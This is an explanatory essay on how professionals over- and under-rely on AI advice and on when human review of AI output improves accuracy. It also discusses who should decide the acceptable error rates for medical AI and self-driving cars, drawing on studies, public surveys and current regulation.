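Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The AI then reports pneumonia, a result nine times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become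 27 to 9, or 75 per cent.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. In the example, a radiologist who multiplied the odds by 3 instead of 9 would stop at 50 per cent. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion. If the AI's result comes from a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, the odds should be multiplied by less than 9, and 75 per cent is too high. So the same radiologists could give the AI too little weight when it disagreed with them and still become too confident when it agreed.

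Doctors can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that diagnoses better than they do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. The typical score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the lost benefit may have come from poor prompting rather than rejected advice, because a doctor who asks a narrow question doesn't see the full diagnosis the chatbot could have given.

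### Confidence in one's own skill

People who think they are good at a task are less likely to take advice, whether or not they are actually good at it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered once, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer, but never learned whether they had been right. The researchers compared the people who rated their own financial skill highest, about a quarter of the sample, with the rest.

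On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts switched to the recommended option 38 per cent of the time and everyone else 73 per cent. The advice was always sound, but refusing it wasn't always a mistake, because each question had two equally good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to a participant who had already chosen the other. Even after adjustment for whether the first choice was good, the self-rated experts' odds of accepting the advice were about a third of everyone else's.

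Another group used an AI that sometimes gave no advice, and were told that it would give advice only when this was likely to help. In this group, self-rated experts accepted advice 53 per cent of the time. Everyone else accepted it 68 per cent of the time, a small decline that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing a machine's advice against their own opinion, and that fewer interruptions make them more receptive. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so the benefit did not come from better advice.

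Real skill was easier to measure in a quiz tournament. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' own answers were right 43 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen AI's 59 per cent, and the teams' final answers 82 per cent. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where that was possible, and failed to adopt an AI's right answer in 3.9 per cent. Both error rates are far lower than in the medical experiments. One reason is that in about half of cases the teams had no answer or little confidence in one, so they had little reason to reject an AI's answer. They accepted one in 96 per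 cent of those cases.

But when one of the AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one in 64.5 per cent of cases. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10 per cent of the time. Agreement is usually a sign that an answer is right, but these players gave it too much weight, as the radiologists seem to have done.

Teams that were better at quizzes were not necessarily better at using AI. Strong teams tended to reject too many of the AI's answers and weak teams to accept too many, while teams in the middle did best at balancing the two. This pattern is tentative because there were only nine teams, but it fits what Wolczynski and colleagues found about confidence.

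### When each error is more common

Professionals can overrely and underrely on the same system, and which they do more often depends partly on their working conditions, including how often the system fails. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer sees long runs of right answers and has little reason to stay alert. The reviewer may miss most of the system's failures and still underrely more often than they overrely, because there are far more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept.

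A heavy workload can lead people to accept the AI's answer when accepting is easy, or to ignore it when consulting the AI is extra work. Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges, and accepting an instruction took only the press of a button. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of three radiology departments, where staff in two stopped using the AI's findings because weighing them took so much effort. Developers and hospitals partly control this effort, since they decide whether the AI's answer is already filled in or has to be opened on another screen.

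Feedback helps people learn which answers to accept, provided it comes soon and concerns the cases in front of them. The quiz players quickly found out whether their AI teammates had been right. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament. But doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a financial adviser may wait years to find out whether advice was sound.

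Confidence matters most when people get no feedback, because they then have little else to judge by. The inexperienced mammogram readers trusted the AI far more than themselves and followed it when it was wrong, while the national security forecasters trusted themselves and ignored advice that would have helped. A junior doctor may therefore need a warning against trusting an AI's output too much, and a consultant a warning against dismissing the same output too quickly.

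### Which findings may be out of date

The cockpit experiments tested simple aids that announced events, and Skitka's students could check every announcement against a gauge that was never wrong. A doctor using a chatbot has no such gauge and may have to read journal articles or order another test to check an answer, so errors of commission could be more common now. Current systems also give arguments for their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly in clinicians. Among the psychology students described earlier, a chatbot that argued for a wrong answer persuaded far more people than a one-line statement did.

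The size of the medical effects may not carry over either. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the main set, and the ChatGPT recommendations were flawed in 50 per cent of cases. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a small sample, but current systems are usually wrong less often. Fewer errors do less total harm, but they probably also give professionals less practice at noticing them. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes.

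The professionals who relied too little on advice in the 2019 forecasting experiment were rejecting a fairly simple algorithm. Models have since overtaken doctors on many written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a recent model, put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 16 per cent for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. Rejecting advice does more harm as the advice improves. Professionals may also have become readier to accept it since 2019, but no repeat of the experiment shows whether they have.

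The explanation based on attention is more likely to hold as AI models change, because it concerns people rather than machines. The same is true of the effect of confidence, which appeared again in 2026 with advice written by a much newer model.

### A human in the loop

Organisations often promise that AI will be safe because there is "a human in the loop", someone who must approve its output or can override it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this safeguard relies on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

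A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more answers than they spoil. In the earlier example of a program that labels X-rays as broken or not broken, Ruth might have to approve each verdict. She rejects half of the wrong verdicts and 5 per cent of the right ones. The table shows the results for 100 X-rays as the program improves.

| Program alone | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Program with Ruth |
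|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right | 10 | 4 | 86% right |
| 90% right | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5% right |
| 98% right | 1 | 4.9 | 94.1% right |

In general, if the program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of its wrong verdicts and *f* of its right ones, review raises accuracy only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Ruth's review stops raising accuracy once the program is more than about 91 per cent accurate. Her judgment is the same in every row, but if she becomes less alert as errors become rarer, as the research on automation bias suggests, her review will stop helping at a lower level of program accuracy.

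In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than AI alone, but when AI alone did better, adding a person made results worse than using AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that human review of medical AI is likely to do harm wherever the AI is consistently better.

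Two of the four have a stake in that conclusion, since one runs an AI health company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that doctors still match or beat AI at some tasks. The quiz teams are a different kind of counterexample, because their final answers were right more often than if they had always picked the better of the two AIs' answers (82 per cent against 78). The questions were written so that people and AI would struggle with different things, and a reviewer adds most when their mistakes differ from the AI's.

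Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. In the last row of the table, Ruth corrects one wrong verdict and changes almost five correct ones to wrong. If the correction catches a missed spinal fracture and the errors send healthy people for a second scan, a hospital may still want her to review the AI's verdicts. To decide, it has to count both kinds of mistake. An organisation that records only how often staff approve the AI's output cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who clicks "accept" without checking.

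The evidence for the common ways of strengthening review is weak. Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person, reminding people to verify or ordering them to verify. A second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that some X-rays go to the AI alone, others to a radiologist alone, and few to both. This avoids the errors radiologists make when they combine the AI's assessment with their own, but it requires knowing in advance which cases the AI handles well.

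When people review AI output, planting known errors among the real cases would measure how many they catch, give them prompt feedback and keep errors common enough that reviewers expect them. Airports use a version of this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes display a weapon that is not in the bag. Hospitals would have to remove each planted error before it reached a patient's record. They would also have to plant correct answers that look doubtful, so that staff don't learn to reject everything unusual.

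## Who should decide when a system is good enough to use

An audit can show how many mistakes a system makes and how many of them a reviewer catches, but it can't show how many are acceptable. Before a hospital lets a program read X-rays alone, somebody has to decide how well it must perform. That person needs an estimate of how often the program fails and an opinion about how bad each failure is.

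### A simple threshold

Suppose radiologists misread a share *q* of wrist X-rays and a program misreads a share *p*. Someone who minds a program's error *w* times as much as a radiologist's can measure all the harm in units of one human error. Over *N* X-rays, the radiologists do *qN* units of harm and the program does *wpN*. The program does less harm when *wpN* is smaller than *qN*, so the hospital should replace the radiologists only if

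*p* < *q*/*w*

If radiologists are wrong 5 per cent of the time and all errors count equally (*w* = 1), the program must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If a program's error counts double (*w* = 2), the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent.

Imagine that Ruth and Owen sit on the hospital committee that has to decide, along with a colleague, Priya.

| | Estimate of the program's error rate | *w* | Threshold | Vote |
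|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 3% | 1 | 5% | For |
| Ruth | 3% | 2 | 2.5% | Against |
| Priya | 2% | 2 | 2.5% | For |

Owen and Ruth agree about how well the program performs, so a test that confirms their estimate will not end their argument. Ruth and Priya weigh errors the same way and disagree only about a fact, which a test could settle. Owen and Priya vote the same way for different reasons, so if an audit found an error rate of 3 per cent, only Priya would change her vote.

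The committee may also care about the radiologists' time. If its members value the time saved on 100 X-rays as much as avoiding two human errors, they can add 2 percentage points to *q*. Ruth's threshold then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, and she would vote for the program. The members could also give missed fractures and false alarms separate weights. If a radiologist will review the program's results, *p* should be the error rate of the two together, which can be higher than the program's alone.

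### What people say they would accept

A radiology department in Copenhagen faced this question on the first day it used a program that diagnoses arthritis of the knee. A local expert thought the program got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year preparing and had tested the program on the hospital's own terms, but was surprised by how sceptical it became. At a morning meeting, the team asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrative staff how often it was acceptable for people, and then AI, to get this diagnosis wrong (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

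On average, the 44 staff would accept an error rate of 11.3 per cent from people and 6.8 per cent from AI, which implies a *w* of about 1.7. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10 to 14 per cent of such X-rays, and the program disagreed on 13 per cent. The staff would therefore accept roughly the current human error rate, but the program would have to cut its error rate by about half.

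This was an informal phone poll in one department, and the team left out one person who would have accepted an 80 per cent error rate from AI. Including that answer raises the average acceptable error rate for AI to about 8.4 per cent. But the staff had all received training about AI and worked alongside the radiologists whose errors they were judging, so strict demands on AI evidently don't come only from people who know little about it.

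People want self-driving cars to be safer than ordinary cars before they accept them. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people in China a series of traffic death rates and asked which they would accept. About half judged ordinary cars and the rest judged self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found the same ratio in South Korea.

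| Road deaths per million people a year | Actual | Half would accept from human drivers | Half would accept from self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85 | 10 | 2.2 |
| China | 188 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Taken literally, these answers would rule out human drivers too. People in China still drive, although the actual death rate there was about 90 times the rate that half the participants said they would accept from human drivers. Stated limits like these are poor guides to what people will tolerate once they depend on something. The ratio between the last two columns is more useful because it was similar in both countries, even though the limits differed widely.

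In three studies with 4,566 participants, Americans were also stricter with machines (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021, *How safe is safe enough?*). Only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver. In the third study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Much of the demand for safety was therefore not specific to machines, because people also want a better than average driver when another person drives them.

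They also think they drive better than average. In the second study, the typical person claimed to drive more safely than 76 per cent of Americans. This affects the threshold because a self-driving car would replace the person's own driving, so the *q* they have in mind is lower than the national average. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct this by telling some participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and became less demanding of taxi drivers, but not significantly less demanding of self-driving cars.

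In the largest of these surveys, the number of errors people would accept from an algorithm did not differ consistently from the number they would accept from a human expert. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked 3,086 Germans about predictions of loan default, reoffending, job performance and health behaviour. Most people underestimated how many errors the algorithms make, and would accept even fewer than they estimated. In these fields, *w* may be close to 1, and the public may expect too much of both algorithms and experts.

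### Why a machine's error might count for more

People can have good reasons for a *w* above 1, though some of it is probably prejudice. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews in Sweden in which participants were far more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer, because they thought error was human and technology should work. Two of them made the stronger point that a tired radiologist may miss a few cancers in a day, while a flaw in a program is repeated at every hospital that uses it. So two systems with the same average error rate can carry different risks of a disaster.

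People also react badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment from 2003 in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 per cent chance of not working. The other had a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. Many chose the first, giving up a whole percentage point of protection to avoid a hundredth of a point of harm. That makes sense only if harm from the vaccine counts at least 100 times as much as a failure to protect. (Some of that weight is reasonable, since a vaccine that doesn't work hurts only people who go on to catch the disease.)

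People can also appear to have a high *w* because they don't believe the published safety figures. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, and told them that the driver or car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Students accepted the risk less readily from the car, which the researchers attributed to lower trust in how it would drive rather than to fear. Perhaps the students did not believe the safety figure. Someone who suspects that the true crash rate is double the published one will want the published rate to be half the human rate, as would someone who believes the published rate but has a *w* of 2.

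An independent audit could satisfy somebody who doubts the official error rate, but not somebody who believes it and thinks a death caused by software is worse than one caused by a person. None of these surveys separates the two groups. A survey could do so by showing people the official error rate and then asking what rate they expect.

### The cost of waiting

Setting a strict safety threshold can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two scenarios for the United States. In the first, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. In the second, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. By 2070, the cars have saved 1.1 million lives in the first scenario and 580,000 in the second.

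Kalra and Groves tested 500 sets of assumptions. According to the summary of the full report, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run. At best, the two policies led to about the same number of deaths, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving many miles on public roads, so that an early start makes every later car safer. Waymo's record weakens that assumption somewhat, because its taxis had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers while its fleet was still small. A city can now require cars to be much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers without waiting until 2040, which suggests that the choice between a mediocre car soon and an excellent one decades later was too stark.

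The public's reaction also matters, because if only 11 per cent of people will ride in a car that is 10 per cent safer, allowing its sale will not save many lives at first. Kalra concedes that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would, and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Kalra and Groves also count every death equally, which amounts to setting *w* at 1. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all human drivers in a year that would otherwise have had 37,000 road deaths, and cut the total by 10 per cent, to 33,300. The cars might have prevented 20,000 of the original deaths and caused 16,300 new ones. Those 16,300 people would have survived with human drivers, and some of them never agreed to share the road with software. Whether 3,700 fewer deaths overall justify this is a moral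 question that can't be settled by modelling traffic.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Whoever decides when a system is good enough needs to know the error rates, and most people don't. The Germans in Rebitschek and colleagues' survey underestimated the errors of algorithms already in use, so a threshold based on their answers would exclude many systems that do no worse than the people they replace. American drivers greatly overrate their own driving, so any threshold they base on it will be too strict for the average driver. An expert body can at least start from the right *q* and *p*.

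A survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reported by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that AI researchers often believe people mistrust AI because they don't understand it, a view called the "deficit model" of the public. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

The evidence suggests that people who know more about AI want stricter rules, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI and found that high scorers supported regulation more strongly. Low scorers were lukewarm about it and more willing to take guidance from AI companies. Self-described experts and frequent users resembled the low scorers. The institute has a stake in this result, but Tully and colleagues, using their own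 tests, similarly found that people who know more about AI are usually less keen to use it.

A better-informed public might estimate error rates more accurately and still want strict thresholds. That removes one argument for leaving the decision to experts, but it doesn't show that those thresholds are right.

Expert self-interest is a bigger problem. Kieslich and colleagues point out that the European Union makes companies chiefly responsible for assessing the risks of their own AI systems and gives them wide discretion over how much risk to call acceptable. A company that has spent years on a product has a reason to choose a *w* near 1. One AI expert at a private company told Pew that responsibility does not play a large part when companies decide how quickly to release something. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial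 or political stake.

People who know a field well often have a stake in it. When RAND published its study of driverless cars, Kalra's husband was the president of Nuro, a company that develops them. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. The study's conclusion may be sound, but readers who mistrust the industry can reasonably ask for someone else to check it. Self-interest can also make experts too strict. Lenskjold and colleagues wonder whether staff demand so much of AI because they fear it will replace them.

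Even an expert with no stake would not be specially qualified to choose *w*. Knowing how a neural network reads an X-ray doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much worse it is for a program to miss a fracture than for a doctor to miss one. Radiologists know more about how a missed fracture affects a patient, which helps, but they don't have to live with the consequences.

### Why weighing errors is a value judgment

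Philosophers of science make a more general version of this argument. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) notes that evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

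Inductive risk is the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that the practical consequences of errors should influence how much evidence scientists demand. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, credits the modern form of this argument to her work published in 2000 and 2009.

The argument applies to Ruth's hospital even if everyone agrees on a threshold of 2.5 per cent. If a statistician tests the program on 1,000 X-rays and finds 22 errors, the error rate is 2.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, so the true rate may well be above the threshold. The statistician would need about 9,200 X-rays, with the same observed rate, to bring the top of the interval below 2.5 per cent. Someone thinking of the patients a bad program would harm will ask for the larger test, while someone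 thinking of the patients now waiting weeks for a reading may accept the smaller one.

One reply is that scientists can report the estimate and its uncertainty and let others decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct, which is a hypothesis like any other.

Douglas added that researchers also make judgments earlier, when they decide what to record. In one of Douglas's examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Dioxin looks more dangerous if a pathologist counts every doubtful slide as a tumour than if they count them all as healthy.

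Error rates for AI have the same weakness. Lenskjold and colleagues note that doctors still debate whether the X-ray criteria for knee arthritis match the condition patients suffer from, and that experts can read the same X-ray differently. So the program's 13 per cent error rate depends on whose reading counted as correct. For a driverless taxi, somebody has to decide whether blocking an ambulance without touching it counts as a failure.

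These points show that experts can't keep values entirely out of their estimates, but how much that matters depends on the case. If a program's error rate is between 1 and 2 per cent under every reasonable way of counting, Ruth's committee doesn't need to ask which way the statistician preferred. If it is 2 per cent by one method and 4 per cent by another, the committee should know that the choice of method decides the vote.

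### The people who bear the errors

If weighing errors is a value judgment, the people affected by the errors have a strong claim to make it. Kieslich and colleagues argue that experts tend to overlook those people's experiences and focus on risks that are easy to count. An expert can count a legal chatbot's wrong answers more easily than measure the effect on a tenant of losing a home without having spoken to a human being.

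Lay users can decide for themselves whether to use some systems. A patient may be able to ask for a person to read their scan, and a nervous passenger can call an ordinary taxi. But a pedestrian can't opt out of other people's driverless cars, and a defendant can't choose how the court works, so those deployments need one threshold for everybody.

Identifying who is affected is also harder than it sounds. A strict threshold for using a program to read X-rays protects patients from the program's mistakes but harms those who wait longer because there are too few radiologists. Patients injured by a mistake can name the program as the cause, while those harmed by a delay usually can't know that a faster reading would have helped them, so they rarely turn up to a consultation about the threshold.

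People who think algorithms are nearly perfect will set thresholds that no system can meet. Some of these mistaken beliefs are easy to correct by telling people the error rates of the system and of the staff it would replace. But the experiment on drivers' self-image suggests that corrections may not change what people demand of a machine. If people learn and believe the facts but still want a car five times as safe, their demand is a preference rather than a mistake. Regulators could still overrule it, for example because delay would cause deaths, but they would have to argue for that openly and couldn't dismiss the demand as ignorance.

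Letting the people affected set the threshold would not remove expert self-interest either. They would still depend on someone else's estimate of *p*, and a company could still skew that estimate by choosing test cases that make its system look good.

### Dividing the work

One compromise, based on the formula, would be for experts to estimate how often people and the system fail, and for a public process to decide how much each kind of failure counts. That process could be a vote in parliament, or a panel of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence for a few days before deciding.

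This arrangement deals with public misinformation better than a poll, because participants would see the error rates before weighing them. It deals with self-interest only if the people who estimate *p* do not work for the company that sells the system. The company would have to submit its product for testing on cases it hasn't seen. The testers should also publish how they treated doubtful cases, and give results under more than one definition of an error where the choice affects them.

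Rudner's argument means that the public process has to settle both *w* and how sure the testers must be before they declare that a system has met the threshold. In the hospital example, this second question is the choice between 1,000 X-rays and 9,200. If a committee set the threshold but let the manufacturer choose the amount of evidence, the manufacturer would be making half the decision.

Asking people for *w* is also awkward, because few have a number in mind. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study set limits on acceptable risk that ordinary cars would not have met. Comparisons are probably easier. A panel could choose between two hospitals, one where doctors miss ten fractures a year and one where a program misses six. Varying the number the program misses would show roughly where opinion changes.

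Panel members would still disagree, and their average answer would not be a moral truth. But anyone could see which part of the decision rests on measurement and which on preference, and could challenge either. On the evidence so far, this is the most defensible of the arrangements, though the case for it rests on argument, because none of these studies compares thresholds set by panels with those set by regulators or companies. The process would also be too slow and expensive to use for every minor piece of software.

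### Whom people want to decide

In surveys, both AI experts and the public want someone other than the companies in charge, but they have little trust in the government either. McClain and colleagues found that about six in ten US adults and 56 per cent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both Democrats (64 per cent) and Republicans (55 per cent) shared this worry. Yet 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in companies.

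Anthropic asked more directly who should decide in a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted through the polling firm YouGov in November and December 2025 (*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, 2026).

| Trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Americans (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43 |
| Federal government | 20 |
| International bodies | 20 |
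| State and local government | 19 |
| AI companies | 15 |

An AI company ran this survey, but its own industry came last, so bias in the company's favour is not an obvious worry. "Independent experts" is a vague label, and respondents may have pictured university scientists, doctors or safety inspectors. Fewer than half chose them, even though the word "independent" already addresses the main objection to experts.

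Although respondents had little trust in the government, 71 per cent wanted it to be involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for companies among their top three choices, and 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability enforces a threshold after a system is in use. A company that must pay for each injury has a reason to hold back a product that causes many, and the damages courts award help determine how much each injury counts.

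Heavy users of AI held much the same views on regulation. Of those who used it every day both at work and at home, 74 per cent wanted the government involved, although this group trusted companies more than other people did. Using AI often doesn't seem to make people want to leave the decision to the companies that make it.

British answers are similar. In NatCen's November 2024 survey, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 72 per cent supported laws on AI and 58 per cent chose an independent regulator to make sure people use it safely. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 41 per cent chose one.

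AI researchers and the British public disagree about who should be responsible for safe use, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. The researchers are willing to accept some of the responsibility, with two-thirds agreeing that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world effects. But O'Donovan and colleagues also see signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists look after the research and society looks after how people use it. When the researchers named their greatest worry about AI, many mentioned misuse, but only about 0.1 per cent (around four out of 3,718) mentioned a lack of public involvement.

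The researchers wanted the public involved "downstream", once a technology exists, and not "upstream", when scientists decide what to build. Deployment thresholds are set downstream, so researchers who hold this view have no reason to exclude the public from setting them. But some upstream choices limit what a threshold can achieve. For example, developers decide during training whether a program should lean towards missing fractures or raising false alarms. A public panel consulted two years later can accept or reject the program but may not be able to change that balance.

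### Who decides now

No regulator publishes a single error rate that medical AI must beat. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device. Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The threshold is therefore the older product's performance, and that product may itself have been compared with a still older one. For the riskiest devices, the FDA weighs the likely health benefits against the likely harms, sometimes after hearing from a panel of outside specialists.

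In the European Union, the manufacturer has to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. For all but the lowest-risk products, a "notified body" checks the evidence. This is a government-approved organisation, often a private company, that the manufacturer pays. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical ones, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Kieslich and colleagues found no requirement in European or German law to consult the people affected.

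Approval also leaves much of the decision to hospitals. The manufacturer of the knee program in Copenhagen intended it to assist a human reader. The department used its unchecked results to direct patients to treatment, and specialists read the X-rays later. An error rate that is harmless when a radiologist is looking at the same X-ray may be harmful when the patient has already gone to the wrong clinic. The staff polled about acceptable errors were, in effect, discussing a threshold that no regulator had set.

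Driverless cars have even fewer fixed thresholds. US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can force a recall if it finds a safety defect, so federal regulators mostly judge the driving after the cars are on the road. States decide whether the cars may operate. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian.

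Britain has come closer to writing a threshold into law. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles, after consulting groups that represent road users and others, with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard sets *w* at 1 but sets a demanding *q*, because careful and competent drivers crash less often than average, so a car that only matched the average driver would not meet it.

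The British standard does not specify a crash rate, and Kalra pointed out in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. Deaths are too rare to show quickly how safe a car is, so officials applying the Act will have to decide how much evidence is enough, and whether to count injuries, near misses or simulated crashes in the meantime.
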